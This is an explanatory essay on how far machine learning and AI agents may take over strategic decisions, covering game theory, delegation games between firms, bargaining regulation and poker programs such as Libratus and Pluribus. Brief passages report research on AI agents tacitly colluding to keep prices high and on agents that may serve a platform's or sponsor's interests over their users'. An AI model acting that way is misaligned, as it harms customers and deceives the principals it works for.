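# Machine learning in markets, politics and bargaining: how far it will replace human judgement, and what would change

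## What strategic decisions are and what is in dispute

A strategic decision is a choice whose result depends on what other people choose. A shop makes one when it sets its coffee price while the shop across the road sets its own. Share traders, bidders at auctions, negotiators, campaign managers and governments facing hostile neighbours make them too. Software that learns from data now makes some of these decisions, especially in trading and pricing. Researchers disagree about how much further this will go and how it would affect markets, negotiations and politics.

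Some of the shopkeeper's other decisions are not strategic. She can use a rain forecast to decide how many umbrellas to order, and her order doesn't change the chance of rain. Pricing coffee is strategic. Suppose she predicts that her rival will charge £8, so she charges £7. He may work this out, or read the label in her window on Monday, and then £8 is no longer his best price. Her prediction goes wrong because she acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* draws the same contrast between kicking a rock and kicking a person. To kick a rock down a hill, you need to know its mass and the slope, but a person will dodge or hit back, based partly on a guess about what you will do next.

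The online reference Econlib gives the usual advice for parties that move in turn, which is to look ahead and reason back. Each party works out how the other side will respond to each possible move, then picks the move with the best outcome. Two shops that print their price lists on the same evening cannot do this, because neither sees the other's prices before setting its own.

### Games, equilibrium and regret

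A domain is strategic when each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists and mathematicians model such domains as games. Suppose the two coffee shops' weekly profits in pounds are as follows, with the first shop's profit listed first.

| | Rival charges £8 | Rival charges £7 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges £8 | 60, 60 | 20, 70 |
| Shop charges £7 | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. Here the only one is for both shops to charge £7. A shop that alone moved to £8 would drop from 40 to 20, and if both charged £8, either could gain 10 by undercutting the other. The single-round equilibrium price, £7, is the competitive price, and any price that firms hold above it is supracompetitive.

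But the shops compete every week. In a repeated game, the same parties face each other more than once, so each can respond to what the other did before. If the rival responds to a cut by charging £7 from then on, the shop that cut its price gains 10 once and loses 20 in every later week. Both may therefore stay at £8 without communicating. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without an agreement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) credits Schelling with an early account of the mechanism, in which the value of future dealings outweighs the gain from cheating now. The mechanism is welcome when it supports disarmament, but in a coffee market it makes customers pay more.

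In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who use the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. The fugitive has reason to avoid the safe bridge because the pursuer will expect him to use it. But the pursuer can predict that too. The fugitive should therefore choose at random, with odds that make all three bridges equally good for the pursuer to watch. Those odds are about 30 per cent for the safe bridge, 33 for the rocks and 37 for the cobras, and they give the fugitive about a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

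Most real decisions are mixed-motive games, in which the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes two countries that dispute a patch of territory, each able to mobilise its army or hold back. With illustrative payoffs, if both mobilise, war is likely and each gets 0; if both hold back, they probably divide the land in peace and each gets 3; if only one mobilises, it takes the land and gets 4 while the other gets 1. This game has three Nash equilibria, two of which have one country mobilising alone. In the third, each mobilises with a probability *p* that makes the other's two options equally good, so that 4(1 − *p*) = *p* + 3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/2. If the loser's payoff rises from 1 to 2, *p* falls to 1/3, which fits the Academy's observation that improving the loser's lot can lower the risk of war.

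The theory alone does not determine which of the three will occur. Schelling thought that people often find one through shared cues. He asked pairs to name the same positive whole number without conferring, and most chose 1.

Regret measures how much better a player would have done over past rounds with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Say the rival charged £7 in six weeks out of ten and £8 in the other four, while the shop charged £8 throughout. The shop earned 6 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 360. A steady £7 would have earned 6 × 40 + 4 × 70 = 520, so its regret is 160, or 16 a week. Many learning programs work by driving average regret per round towards zero. But regret is calculated as if the rival's prices would have stayed the same whatever the shop did. If both shops charged £8 for ten weeks, each earned 600 and has a regret of 100, because £7 against a constant £8 would have earned 10 × 70 =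 700. If one shop had cut its price to £7 in the first week and the rival had matched it from the second week on, that shop would have earned only 70 + 9 × 40 = 430.

### Who, or what, makes the decision

Some pricing software follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand, such as "match the rival, minus one penny". A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience, not only from hand-written rules. A learned pricing program might try several coffee prices, record the profit from each and shift towards the more profitable ones. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a learned system that reads and writes language after training on very large amounts of text. An AI agent is a learned system, today usually built on an LLM, that takes actions for a person or firm over several steps. An agent told to restock the coffee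 might look up suppliers, write to three of them, compare the replies and place an order.

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Economists have long studied what goes wrong between principals and human agents, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, extend this work to AI agents. Neither an employment contract nor a training target covers every case, so nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising, even if it optimises very well.

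How much the principal hands over varies. Delegation means letting a system decide within limits that people set beforehand, whereas with advice a person still makes each decision. Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Four levels are enough for strategic decisions.

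| Step | Who decides | The coffee price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person decides alone | The owner looks across the road and picks a price |
| 2 | A machine advises | Software suggests £7.40, and the owner accepts or changes it |
| 3 | A machine decides within limits | Software moves the price between £6.50 and £9 without asking |
| 4 | Machines decide on all sides, and people set only goals and rules | Software prices the coffee in both shops; the owners choose its goal and the law restricts its methods |

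*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, which is step 2. The collaborator and the consultant fall near the line between steps 2 and 3. The last two levels belong to step 3: the agent contacts an approver only when it is blocked or faces a risky action, and an observer can do little more than watch. None of the five corresponds to step 4, because they describe one agent and its user, whereas step 4 depends on what every other party in the domain is doing.

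The steps measure autonomy, not skill. As Feng and colleagues point out, a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. For example, a one-line price-matching rule may be at step 3 while a powerful LLM is at step 2. The formal arrangement also does not always match the practice. An owner who accepts every suggested price without reading it is formally at step 2 but effectively at step 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists over-reliance as a risk even at the low end of the autonomy scales.

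### People and machines in the same market

People and machines deal with one another in a wide range of markets and forums between step 1 and step 4. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on these interactions in five situations: competition, coordination, cooperation, the spread of information and behaviour, and group decisions. They chose examples to illustrate a framework rather than searching the literature systematically, so the review is a better guide to which kinds of effect occur than to how often they do.

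Their premise is that nobody can work out the result of a mixed system from the behaviour of the people alone or of the machines alone. They separate three sources of difference. First, machines make different decisions from the people they replace. If a shop installs pricing software and tells no one, the outcome changes even if the rival shopkeeper across the road carries on as before, because the software prices differently from its owner. Second, the interactions change. People treat machines differently from people (in experiments they cooperate less with a partner they know to be a bot), and machines also deal with other machines. Third, once people suspect that software is in use, they may change how they behave towards each other.

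The effects can be good or bad, sometimes both in one situation. Bots that acted slightly at random and were placed at well-connected points in a network helped groups of people coordinate faster. Bots that had learned from human behaviour adapted more slowly, and groups that mixed them with people did worse than groups of only people or only bots. In online auctions, programs that bid in the last moments gain their users almost nothing and discourage first-time bidders from returning. For competitive markets as a whole, Tsvetkova and colleagues list easier trading and more accurate prices among the benefits, and price spikes, crashes and higher consumer prices among the harms.

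Writing in 2024, they also describe the algorithms in these systems as relatively simple, with few using sophisticated machine learning. According to Hadfield and Koh, OpenAI did not release Operator, its first agent able to use a web browser by typing and clicking, until January 2025. Most of the review therefore concerns simpler software than today's agents, and its findings may not apply to them.

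### Three consequences and how to measure them

Competition is the easiest of the three to quantify. An economist can compare the actual price with the competitive price, or measure how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the most the firms could earn together. In the coffee example, the competitive profit is 40 a week and the maximum is 60, so shops averaging 55 have gone three quarters of the way. It also matters who gains. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which trading programs made a market more efficient, possibly at the expense of human traders.

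Stability concerns sudden or damaging breakdowns. Researchers can measure a crash by how far and how fast prices fall, and a price war by how long it lasts and how deep the cuts go. They can also count how often disputes between states escalate to force, or what share of negotiations fail even though some deal would have suited both sides. Findings can depend on the length of the period studied. According to the review, high-frequency trading programs, which rapidly place large numbers of orders, regularly reduce price swings over short periods but may increase them over longer ones.

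Predictability is whether anyone can forecast the outcome, and the shopkeeper's difficulty applies here too. Machine learning researchers call a forecast performative when it changes the thing it forecasts. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, such a forecast either becomes wrong or makes itself come true. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954 Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still match it on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed how to find such forecasts efficiently, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

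But Perdomo also proves that such a forecast can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and still explain none of the variation in what happens. A forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of a price rise every week, and sees a rise in half the weeks, is calibrated but no help to a shopkeeper. The proof also assumes that people's reaction to a given forecast stays the same, whereas a rival that keeps learning may change its reaction. A useful test of predictability must therefore measure how much a forecast narrows down the outcome, as well as whether it is right on average. Another test is whether play settles at a Nash equilibrium, though in the territorial dispute even that would leave three possibilities open.

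The three consequences don't always change together. If two shops keep the price of coffee at £8 for a year, their prices are stable and easy to predict, but their customers overpay throughout.

### The dispute

The first disagreement is about how far the takeover will go.

- Some expect machines to face one another routinely: Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, predict that autonomous, adaptive agents will have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a person in the loop, and *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) concludes from simulated markets, where firms choose production and investment, that LLMs can already guide firm-wide strategy.
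- Those who expect machines to stay mostly at steps 2 and 3 can point to *Defining AI Agents*, which states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.
- Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is.

The second is about whether the results will be better or worse.

- The hopeful position on competition, which Hadfield and Koh set out alongside its dangers, is that agents able to search and compare at little cost will bring markets closer to the textbook ideal.
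- The worried position, that of Hammond and colleagues, is that interacting agents will fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude where people want them to compete.
- Tsvetkova and colleagues hold that the result depends on the mixture, and that similar machines acting on similar information are a particular danger to stability.
- On predictability, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents can settle into equilibrium play without special training.
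- *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, with LLM agents departing from equilibrium reasoning in a systematic way.
- Hadfield and Koh think the evidence on how AI agents behave is still too thin to assume that economic models of people will fit them.

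## Why people hand strategic decisions to machines, and what holds them back

### The case for wide takeover

Buyers have to find suppliers, compare their offers, haggle and check the contract, all of which adds to the cost of a deal beyond the price. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents will lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. Suppose a café owner's time is worth £30 an hour, and comparing suppliers would take her two hours and save her £40. She would lose £20 by doing it herself, so she doesn't. If an agent can do it for £1, she gains £39, and a decision that nobody used to make is now worth making.

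A good human buyer can attend to only one negotiation at a time, and hiring a second buyer means paying a second salary. Software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running copies. An owner with forty suppliers could therefore run forty negotiations at once.

Speed adds to the pressure to delegate decisions to machines. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes markets in which agents find services, agree terms and trade faster than people can coordinate. If an offer expires after two seconds, an agent's owner who insists on approving each deal will miss it. Share traders have already been through a similar race for speed.

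Some people delegate to commit themselves to a strategy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants who handed a game over to an agent could not change course partway through, so anger at the other players had less effect on the result. In a simulated population where delegation was optional, picking a ready-made agent did best in the long run.

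These savings don't account for the problems that agents may create. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion, because suppliers may be overwhelmed with requests if asking for a quote takes no effort, and of prices that become harder to compare. They leave the overall effect on welfare to future measurement. Whatever that effect is, a firm may still have to delegate because its rivals have. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents will also deal with one another more as they spread.

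### Two firms that both lose by delegating

Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled that pressure for human managers. Two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price is *P* = 120 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If the rival produces *q*₂, firm 1's profit is (90 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, which is highest at *q*₁ = (90 − *q*₂)/2. The same formula holds for firm 2, so in equilibrium each firm produces 30, the price is 60 and each makes a profit of 30 × 30 = 900.

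Now the owner of firm 1 hands the output decision to an agent. She tells it to maximise α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue, and lets the rival see the instruction. Revenue ignores cost, so the agent's objective is (*P* − 30α)*q*₁, and it acts as though each unit cost only 30α. Her best choice is α = 0.25, which makes the apparent cost 7.5. The agent's best output rises to (112.5 − *q*₂)/2. The rival expects this and produces less, and the two outputs settle at 45 and 22.5. The price falls to 52.5, firm 1 earns 22.5 × 45 = 1012.5, and the rival earns 506.25. The owner wants only profit, but she earns more by giving her agent a different goal, because the rival responds by cutting its output.

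The rival can do the same. When both owners choose their instructions this way, both set α = 0.4. Each agent then treats the unit cost as 12, each firm produces 36, the price is 48 and each firm earns 18 × 36 = 648.

| | Rival chooses output itself | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses output itself | 900, 900 | 506.25, 1012.5 |
| Firm delegates | 1012.5, 506.25 | 648, 648 |

Each firm earns more by delegating, whatever its rival does, so both delegate and each earns 252 less than if neither had. Buyers gain more than the two firms lose together. Their surplus, the total difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 1,800 to 2,592.

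Neither agent has disobeyed or made a mistake. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own principal won't prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge, and this game is a small example. The agent also doesn't need to be better than its owner at choosing output, because the whole gain comes from the instruction.

The effect is strongest when there are few firms. With ten firms in this market, the weight on profit would be about 0.73, and with a hundred about 0.97, so agents in a crowded market would have a goal very close to plain profit. Fanti, Gori and Sodini find in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that the dilemma can disappear when managers bargain with owners over their contracts. An AI agent doesn't bargain over its pay, although the company that sells it might.

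Fershtman and Judd's result also requires the owners to be uncertain about the market. If an owner knew demand and costs in advance, she could order her agent to produce exactly 30. The rival could not get that agent to change its output, and profits of 900 each would again be an equilibrium, one that both owners prefer. But an owner who can't foresee conditions wants an agent that responds to them, and such an agent will also respond to the instructions the rival owner gives her own agent.

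The choice between AI models can have the same structure. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an invented example in which two parties send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices, which gives it more bargaining power. When each party acts in its own interest, both choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool, for a payoff of 3.90 each. With two strong models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

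### When firms set prices instead

Outputs in the first game are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, its rival's best reply is to produce less. Prices are usually strategic complements, so when one firm raises its price, the other's best reply is to raise its own. *Multimarket Oligopoly* uses this distinction to work out whether an aggressive move in one market helps or hurts a firm in another. The result of the delegation game also reverses when the firms' choices are complements instead of substitutes.

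In a simple example, two firms sell similar but not identical goods that cost 30 a unit to make. Each firm's sales equal 96 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both owners simply maximise profit, each charges 52 and earns 968. An owner who delegates wants her rival to see that her agent will keep its price high. Fershtman and Judd's equations give α = 1.1 for both firms, which penalises sales. Each agent therefore acts as though a unit cost 33, the price rises to 54 and each firm earns 1,008. If only one firm delegates, it earns about 972 and its rival about 1,003, so the firm that didn't delegate gains more. Customers pay more whether one firm delegates or both do.

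Whether delegation helps buyers therefore depends partly on whether the agents control output or prices. A delivery company deciding how many vans to run is closer to the output game, while the two coffee shops are in the price game.

The contrast also depends on what instructions the owners can give. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001), each owner can put a weight on the rival's profit as well as her own. In the paper's example, production costs nothing, and each firm sells 1 − its own price + *z* × the rival's price. With *z* = 0.5 and no delegation, firms charge 0.67 if they compete on price and 0.80 if they compete on output. With delegation they charge 0.75 in both cases, so delegation still hurts buyers under price competition and helps them under output competition. Owners in price competition give the rival's profit a weight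 of +1/3, which makes their managers less aggressive, while owners in output competition give it −1/5, which makes their managers more aggressive.

Instructions that reward a competitor's profit could get an owner into legal trouble. Fershtman and Judd leave them out of their model partly because such rewards might be illegal, since they so plainly help firms collude.

### What the rival has to see

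All of these results depend on the rival knowing the instruction. Suppose firm 1 in the output game secretly sets α = 0.25. The rival still produces 30, the agent produces 41.25, the price drops to 48.75 and firm 1 earns about 773 instead of 900. A secret order to sell aggressively hurts the owner who gives it, so a rival has little reason to believe a rumour that such an order exists.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He adds that these conditions typically fail. When they do, he finds, terms that an owner wrote only to motivate her agent or to share risk may also commit the agent. *Unobserved Delegation* describes further exceptions, which depend partly on whether the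 game may be repeated.

According to *Commitments with Third Parties*, even a visible and irrevocable contract with an agent helps a principal only if she can stop talking to the agent or keep the agent from talking to the opponent. If all three can keep bargaining, she does no better than she would have alone.

The owner of an AI agent can usually rewrite its instructions in a minute without rivals seeing, so the instructions are a weak commitment. But an owner who wants to be believed could publish the agent's code, whereas a manager can't publish his intentions. Rivals might also learn the instructions by watching the agent, as Fershtman and Judd expect managers to do over repeated play. Hadfield and Koh point to research on agents that choose their moves by predicting how other agents will play.

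Commitment is a central concern of *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton considers AI that would change the world as much as agriculture or industry did, and how dealings between powerful parties might then go disastrously wrong. Machines could change three things: how credibly the parties can commit themselves, whether they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model one another.

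More credible commitments could do a lot of good. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have made large gains from trade possible. But commitments can also be dangerous, as the game of Chicken shows. Two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0; if only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1; if neither does, each gets −10. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each drives on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other will then do better to swerve. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they are certain to crash. Clifton fears that AI systems or their overseers will rush to commit first for the same reason, and doubts that transparency always helps. Close monitoring can reveal a dangerous commitment in time, but it also gives people a reason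 to make one, since a commitment only sways the other side if they can see it.

### A technology that nobody uses

In the delegation game, the rules of the market are fixed. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, add a regulator who chooses them. In their bargaining game, Alice and Bob each pick an LLM to negotiate the split of a sum of money that shrinks with every round of delay. The regulator decides whether the agents can exchange written messages, whether each knows how patient the other is, and whether the number of rounds is limited. It works out which LLMs Alice and Bob would pick under each set of rules, then adopts the fairest rules.

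At first Alice and Bob have four LLMs to choose from. The regulator adopts a set of rules called Market 4, under which Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth LLM. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. Market 8 now has a higher fairness score, 0.990, so the regulator switches to it. Neither party uses the fifth LLM under Market 8, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice gained from releasing it because the regulator changed the rules to avoid the drop in fairness that her using it would have caused.

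Shapira and colleagues used a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 LLMs in bargaining, trade and persuasion games to set the payoffs in over 50,000 contests. In each contest, they added one LLM to the parties' choices and solved the game again. Often one party gained and the other lost, and in about a third of those cases neither used the new LLM. Adding an LLM tended to help when the regulator wanted the largest total gain, but often backfired when it wanted fairness.

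Shapira and colleagues conclude that regulators should keep updating the rules. In their simulations, a regulator who left the rules alone after a release did worse by its own measure in roughly 40 per cent of cases. But Alice's trick works only because the regulator updates the rules, which is the remedy they recommend. Real regulators are also slower than the simulated one and can't calculate what every set of rules would lead to. The "release" was a step in the researchers' calculation, and the simulations don't show whether any company has released a model for such a reason.

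### What holds people back

Records of past play can mislead a program because they show how opponents behaved against someone else. Suppose firm 1 in the output game trains a program on years in which both firms produced 30. The rival's output never changes in those records, so the program would predict that producing 45 cuts firm 1's profit from 900 to 675. But if the rival sees the program's instructions to produce 45 and reduces its own output to 22.5, firm 1 earns 1012.5. A program can also make the opposite mistake, choosing a move that used to work but now fails because opponents have learned how to answer it. More records of the same kind won't correct these mistakes, so the firm has to try things out, and its opponents learn from the trials too.

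A coffee shop can test a new price every day, but a company may negotiate one large merger in a decade, and a government may face a given kind of crisis once in a generation. An estimate of a success rate near one half has a typical error of half a percentage point after 10,000 independent trials and ten points after 25, and real crises are neither independent nor alike. Simulation supplies some of the missing trials. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, LLMs choosing production and investment adjusted to their circumstances rather than acting at random or by rote. But it can take years to learn whether a real factory was a good investment, and by then the market that the simulation copied may have changed.

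Opponents may also be able to exploit AI agents more widely than human negotiators, because a trick that works on one copy of a popular agent may work on every copy. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments in which some AI agents could get much better deals than others, so the owner of a weaker agent gets a worse deal, perhaps without noticing.

A user may also not know whose interests the agent serves. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a shopper whose agent saves hours of work and finds an acceptable price. The shopper cannot tell whether a better offer existed or whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that act in markets for their users, notes that an agent run by a platform may serve the platform's interests instead. It treats certifying such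 agents' loyalty as an unsolved problem.

If a deal goes wrong, somebody has to answer for it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes how more parties become involved when a bank hands a task to an agent, which relies on one company's model, another's data and a third's payment service. Hammond and colleagues call for work on who is morally and legally responsible for harm that no single system caused. Until courts and legislators settle that question, a cautious firm has good reason to keep a person signing off on its deals.

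But the person who signs off on a decision may have little control over it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A manager who chooses among three options on her screen has formal authority. If software selected those options and described the trade-offs, much of the real authority lies with the software, and she is unlikely to ask for a fourth option she has never seen. The need for a responsible person may therefore slow the transfer of formal authority to machines more than the transfer of real authority.

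Other people can also refuse to deal with a machine. Since people tend to cooperate less with known bots, an agent may get worse terms than a person making the same offers. A foreign government may want a promise from someone who would be ashamed to break it. Voters may object if a mayor lets software decide, since they can dismiss her but not the software. Some people also like running their own errands. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) raise this objection themselves in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a set of slides on the argument about transaction costs, and cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes.

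These obstacles matter more in some settings than in others. An online shop that reprices thousands of products gets plenty of feedback, can survive a bad day and has customers who may not know or care who set the price. A foreign minister has none of those advantages. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends "bounded autonomy", under which firms delegate only as much as they safely can, even if the machine could handle more. Bounded autonomy is step 3 on the scale from a person deciding alone to machines deciding on all sides. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of advanced agents interacting with one another were still rare, though they expected them to become much more widespread. Some already traded million-dollar assets, and others recommended actions to commanders in battle.

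Clifton warns that cooperation could fail catastrophically even if people still make the decisions themselves, with the help of narrow but powerful AI tools.

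## Poker and Diplomacy: machines that beat expert players

Programs have beaten strong human players at two games of bluffing and bargaining. Libratus won at two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus at six-player poker in 2019. In 2022 Cicero did well at Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances and often break them. Two-player poker came first because it is a zero-sum game, which a program can learn by playing against itself. Diplomacy was harder because its players need each other's help, and a program that practises only against copies of itself doesn't learn how people cooperate.

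### Regret matching

Strong poker programs learn by variants of regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. For each action, the program keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the ones it chose. It picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) adds a third round. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

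| Round | Program | Opponent | Total regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Odds for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | rock | scissors | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In round 1 the program lost with rock. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. In round 2 it lost with scissors, when rock would have been 1 better and paper 2 better. In round 3 it won with rock, when paper would have been 2 worse and scissors 1 worse. Over the three rounds, rock, paper and scissors each total 1.

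An opponent who knew the method could exploit it by playing scissors, which can't lose because the program never plays rock after round 1. Developers therefore train the program against a copy of itself. The odds of each move keep swinging during training, but Neller and Lanctot note that in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each side's odds over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each move one third of the time.

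*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives a limit on how slowly regret per round can fall. After *T* rounds with *A* actions, total regret is at most Δ√*A*√*T*, where Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, where Δ is 2 and *A* is 3, regret per round is at most about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0035 after a million.

### From one choice to a whole hand of poker

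A poker strategy has to cover every combination of cards and bets that a player might see. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) points out that the number of complete strategies grows so fast that a program can't store a regret total for each one. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead stores a total for each action at each decision point. A decision point includes all the situations that look the same to the player, whatever cards the opponent holds. CFR weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would bring the game to that point. The regret for the whole game is no larger than the sum of these regrets, so keeping each of them low keeps the total low.

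Suppose there is £100 in the pot, and Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. Bob can't tell which. Ann can bet £100 or check, which means adding nothing and showing her cards. If she bets, Bob can call by matching her £100, or fold and give up the pot. Both start by choosing at random.

With the strong hand, Ann earns £150 on average by betting and £100 by checking, so she soon bets it every time. Half of her first bets are bluffs, so Bob gains £50 on average by calling, and he soon calls every time. Each bluff now loses Ann £100, so she stops bluffing. Once she bets only the strong hand, each call loses Bob £100, so he starts to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable again. Over many rounds, their average play settles at Ann bluffing with half of her worthless hands and Bob calling half of her bets.

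In this equilibrium Ann earns £75 a hand on average. Bob could hold her to £50 by folding to every bet if she never bluffed, or by calling every bet if she always bluffed. A strategy's exploitability is how much less it earns against its worst-case opponent than equilibrium play would. It is £25 for never bluffing and for always bluffing, and zero for the equilibrium strategy.

### One opponent or several

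In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can't gain by deviating from an equilibrium strategy, so a player who uses one at least breaks even on average if the two take turns in each seat. That player may still win less than they could. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with equal odds only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Poker is complicated enough that human opponents keep making mistakes, and equilibrium play profits from those.

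The guarantee no longer holds when there is a third player. If one player changes strategy, money can move from the second to the third, even if the second plays an equilibrium strategy perfectly. Players may also follow different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this problem with lemonade sellers on a ring who want to stand as far apart as possible. If the ring is a clock face, three sellers could stand at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or at 10, 2 and 6. If the first seller follows the first plan, the second follows the second and the third follows the third, they end up at 12, 5 and 6, with two of them almost side by side even though each played their part in an equilibrium.

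### Libratus and Pluribus

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, shares up to five more with the table, and bets in up to four rounds. Researchers had already found a nearly exact solution to a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹³ decision points. The no-limit version, where players may bet any amount they have, has about 10¹⁶¹, far too many for a computer to check each one even once.

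Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus dealt with this. Libratus first used CFR to solve a smaller game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same, since betting $101 is hardly different from betting $100. This gave it a rough strategy, or blueprint, for the whole game. During play it worked out a finer strategy for the rest of each hand, usually from the third betting round onwards.

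Searching during play is harder in poker than in chess. A rock-paper-scissors program that looks one move ahead, and assumes its opponent is equally likely to make each choice, will find rock as good as any other move. It might then play rock every time and lose to an opponent who notices. Libratus therefore looked for a strategy that, by its estimates, would leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent held. It also calculated a fresh response when an opponent bet an amount that its simplified game had left out. In a small version of poker, rounding such bets to a familiar size gave an exploitability of 146.5 big blinds per 100 hands, and calculating a fresh response cut this to 11.9. (The big blind is a compulsory opening bet, which players use as a unit for winnings.) Overnight, Libratus computed responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used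 most.

Over 20 days in January 2017, Libratus played four professionals who specialised in two-player poker. It beat each of them and finished ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

Pluribus also began with a blueprint from self-play, but its search needed less computing power. It looked only a few moves ahead, then let each player continue with either the blueprint or one of three variants, which folded, called or raised more often. A one-sided strategy would do badly against at least one of these, so the search favoured balanced play. Pluribus faced professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one test, a single copy played against five people at a time, drawn from a group of 13. In the other, five copies played against one person, either Darren Elias or Chris Ferguson.

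| | Libratus | Pluribus with five people | Five copies of Pluribus with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 120,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Big blinds won per 100 hands | 14.7 | 4.8 (standard error 2.5) | 3.2 (standard error 1.5) |
| Computing for the strategy | about 15 million core hours | 12,400 core hours | same program |

A core hour is one processor core working for one hour. Brown and Sandholm estimate that computing Pluribus's blueprint cost about $144 at cloud prices. The figure for Libratus comes from Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

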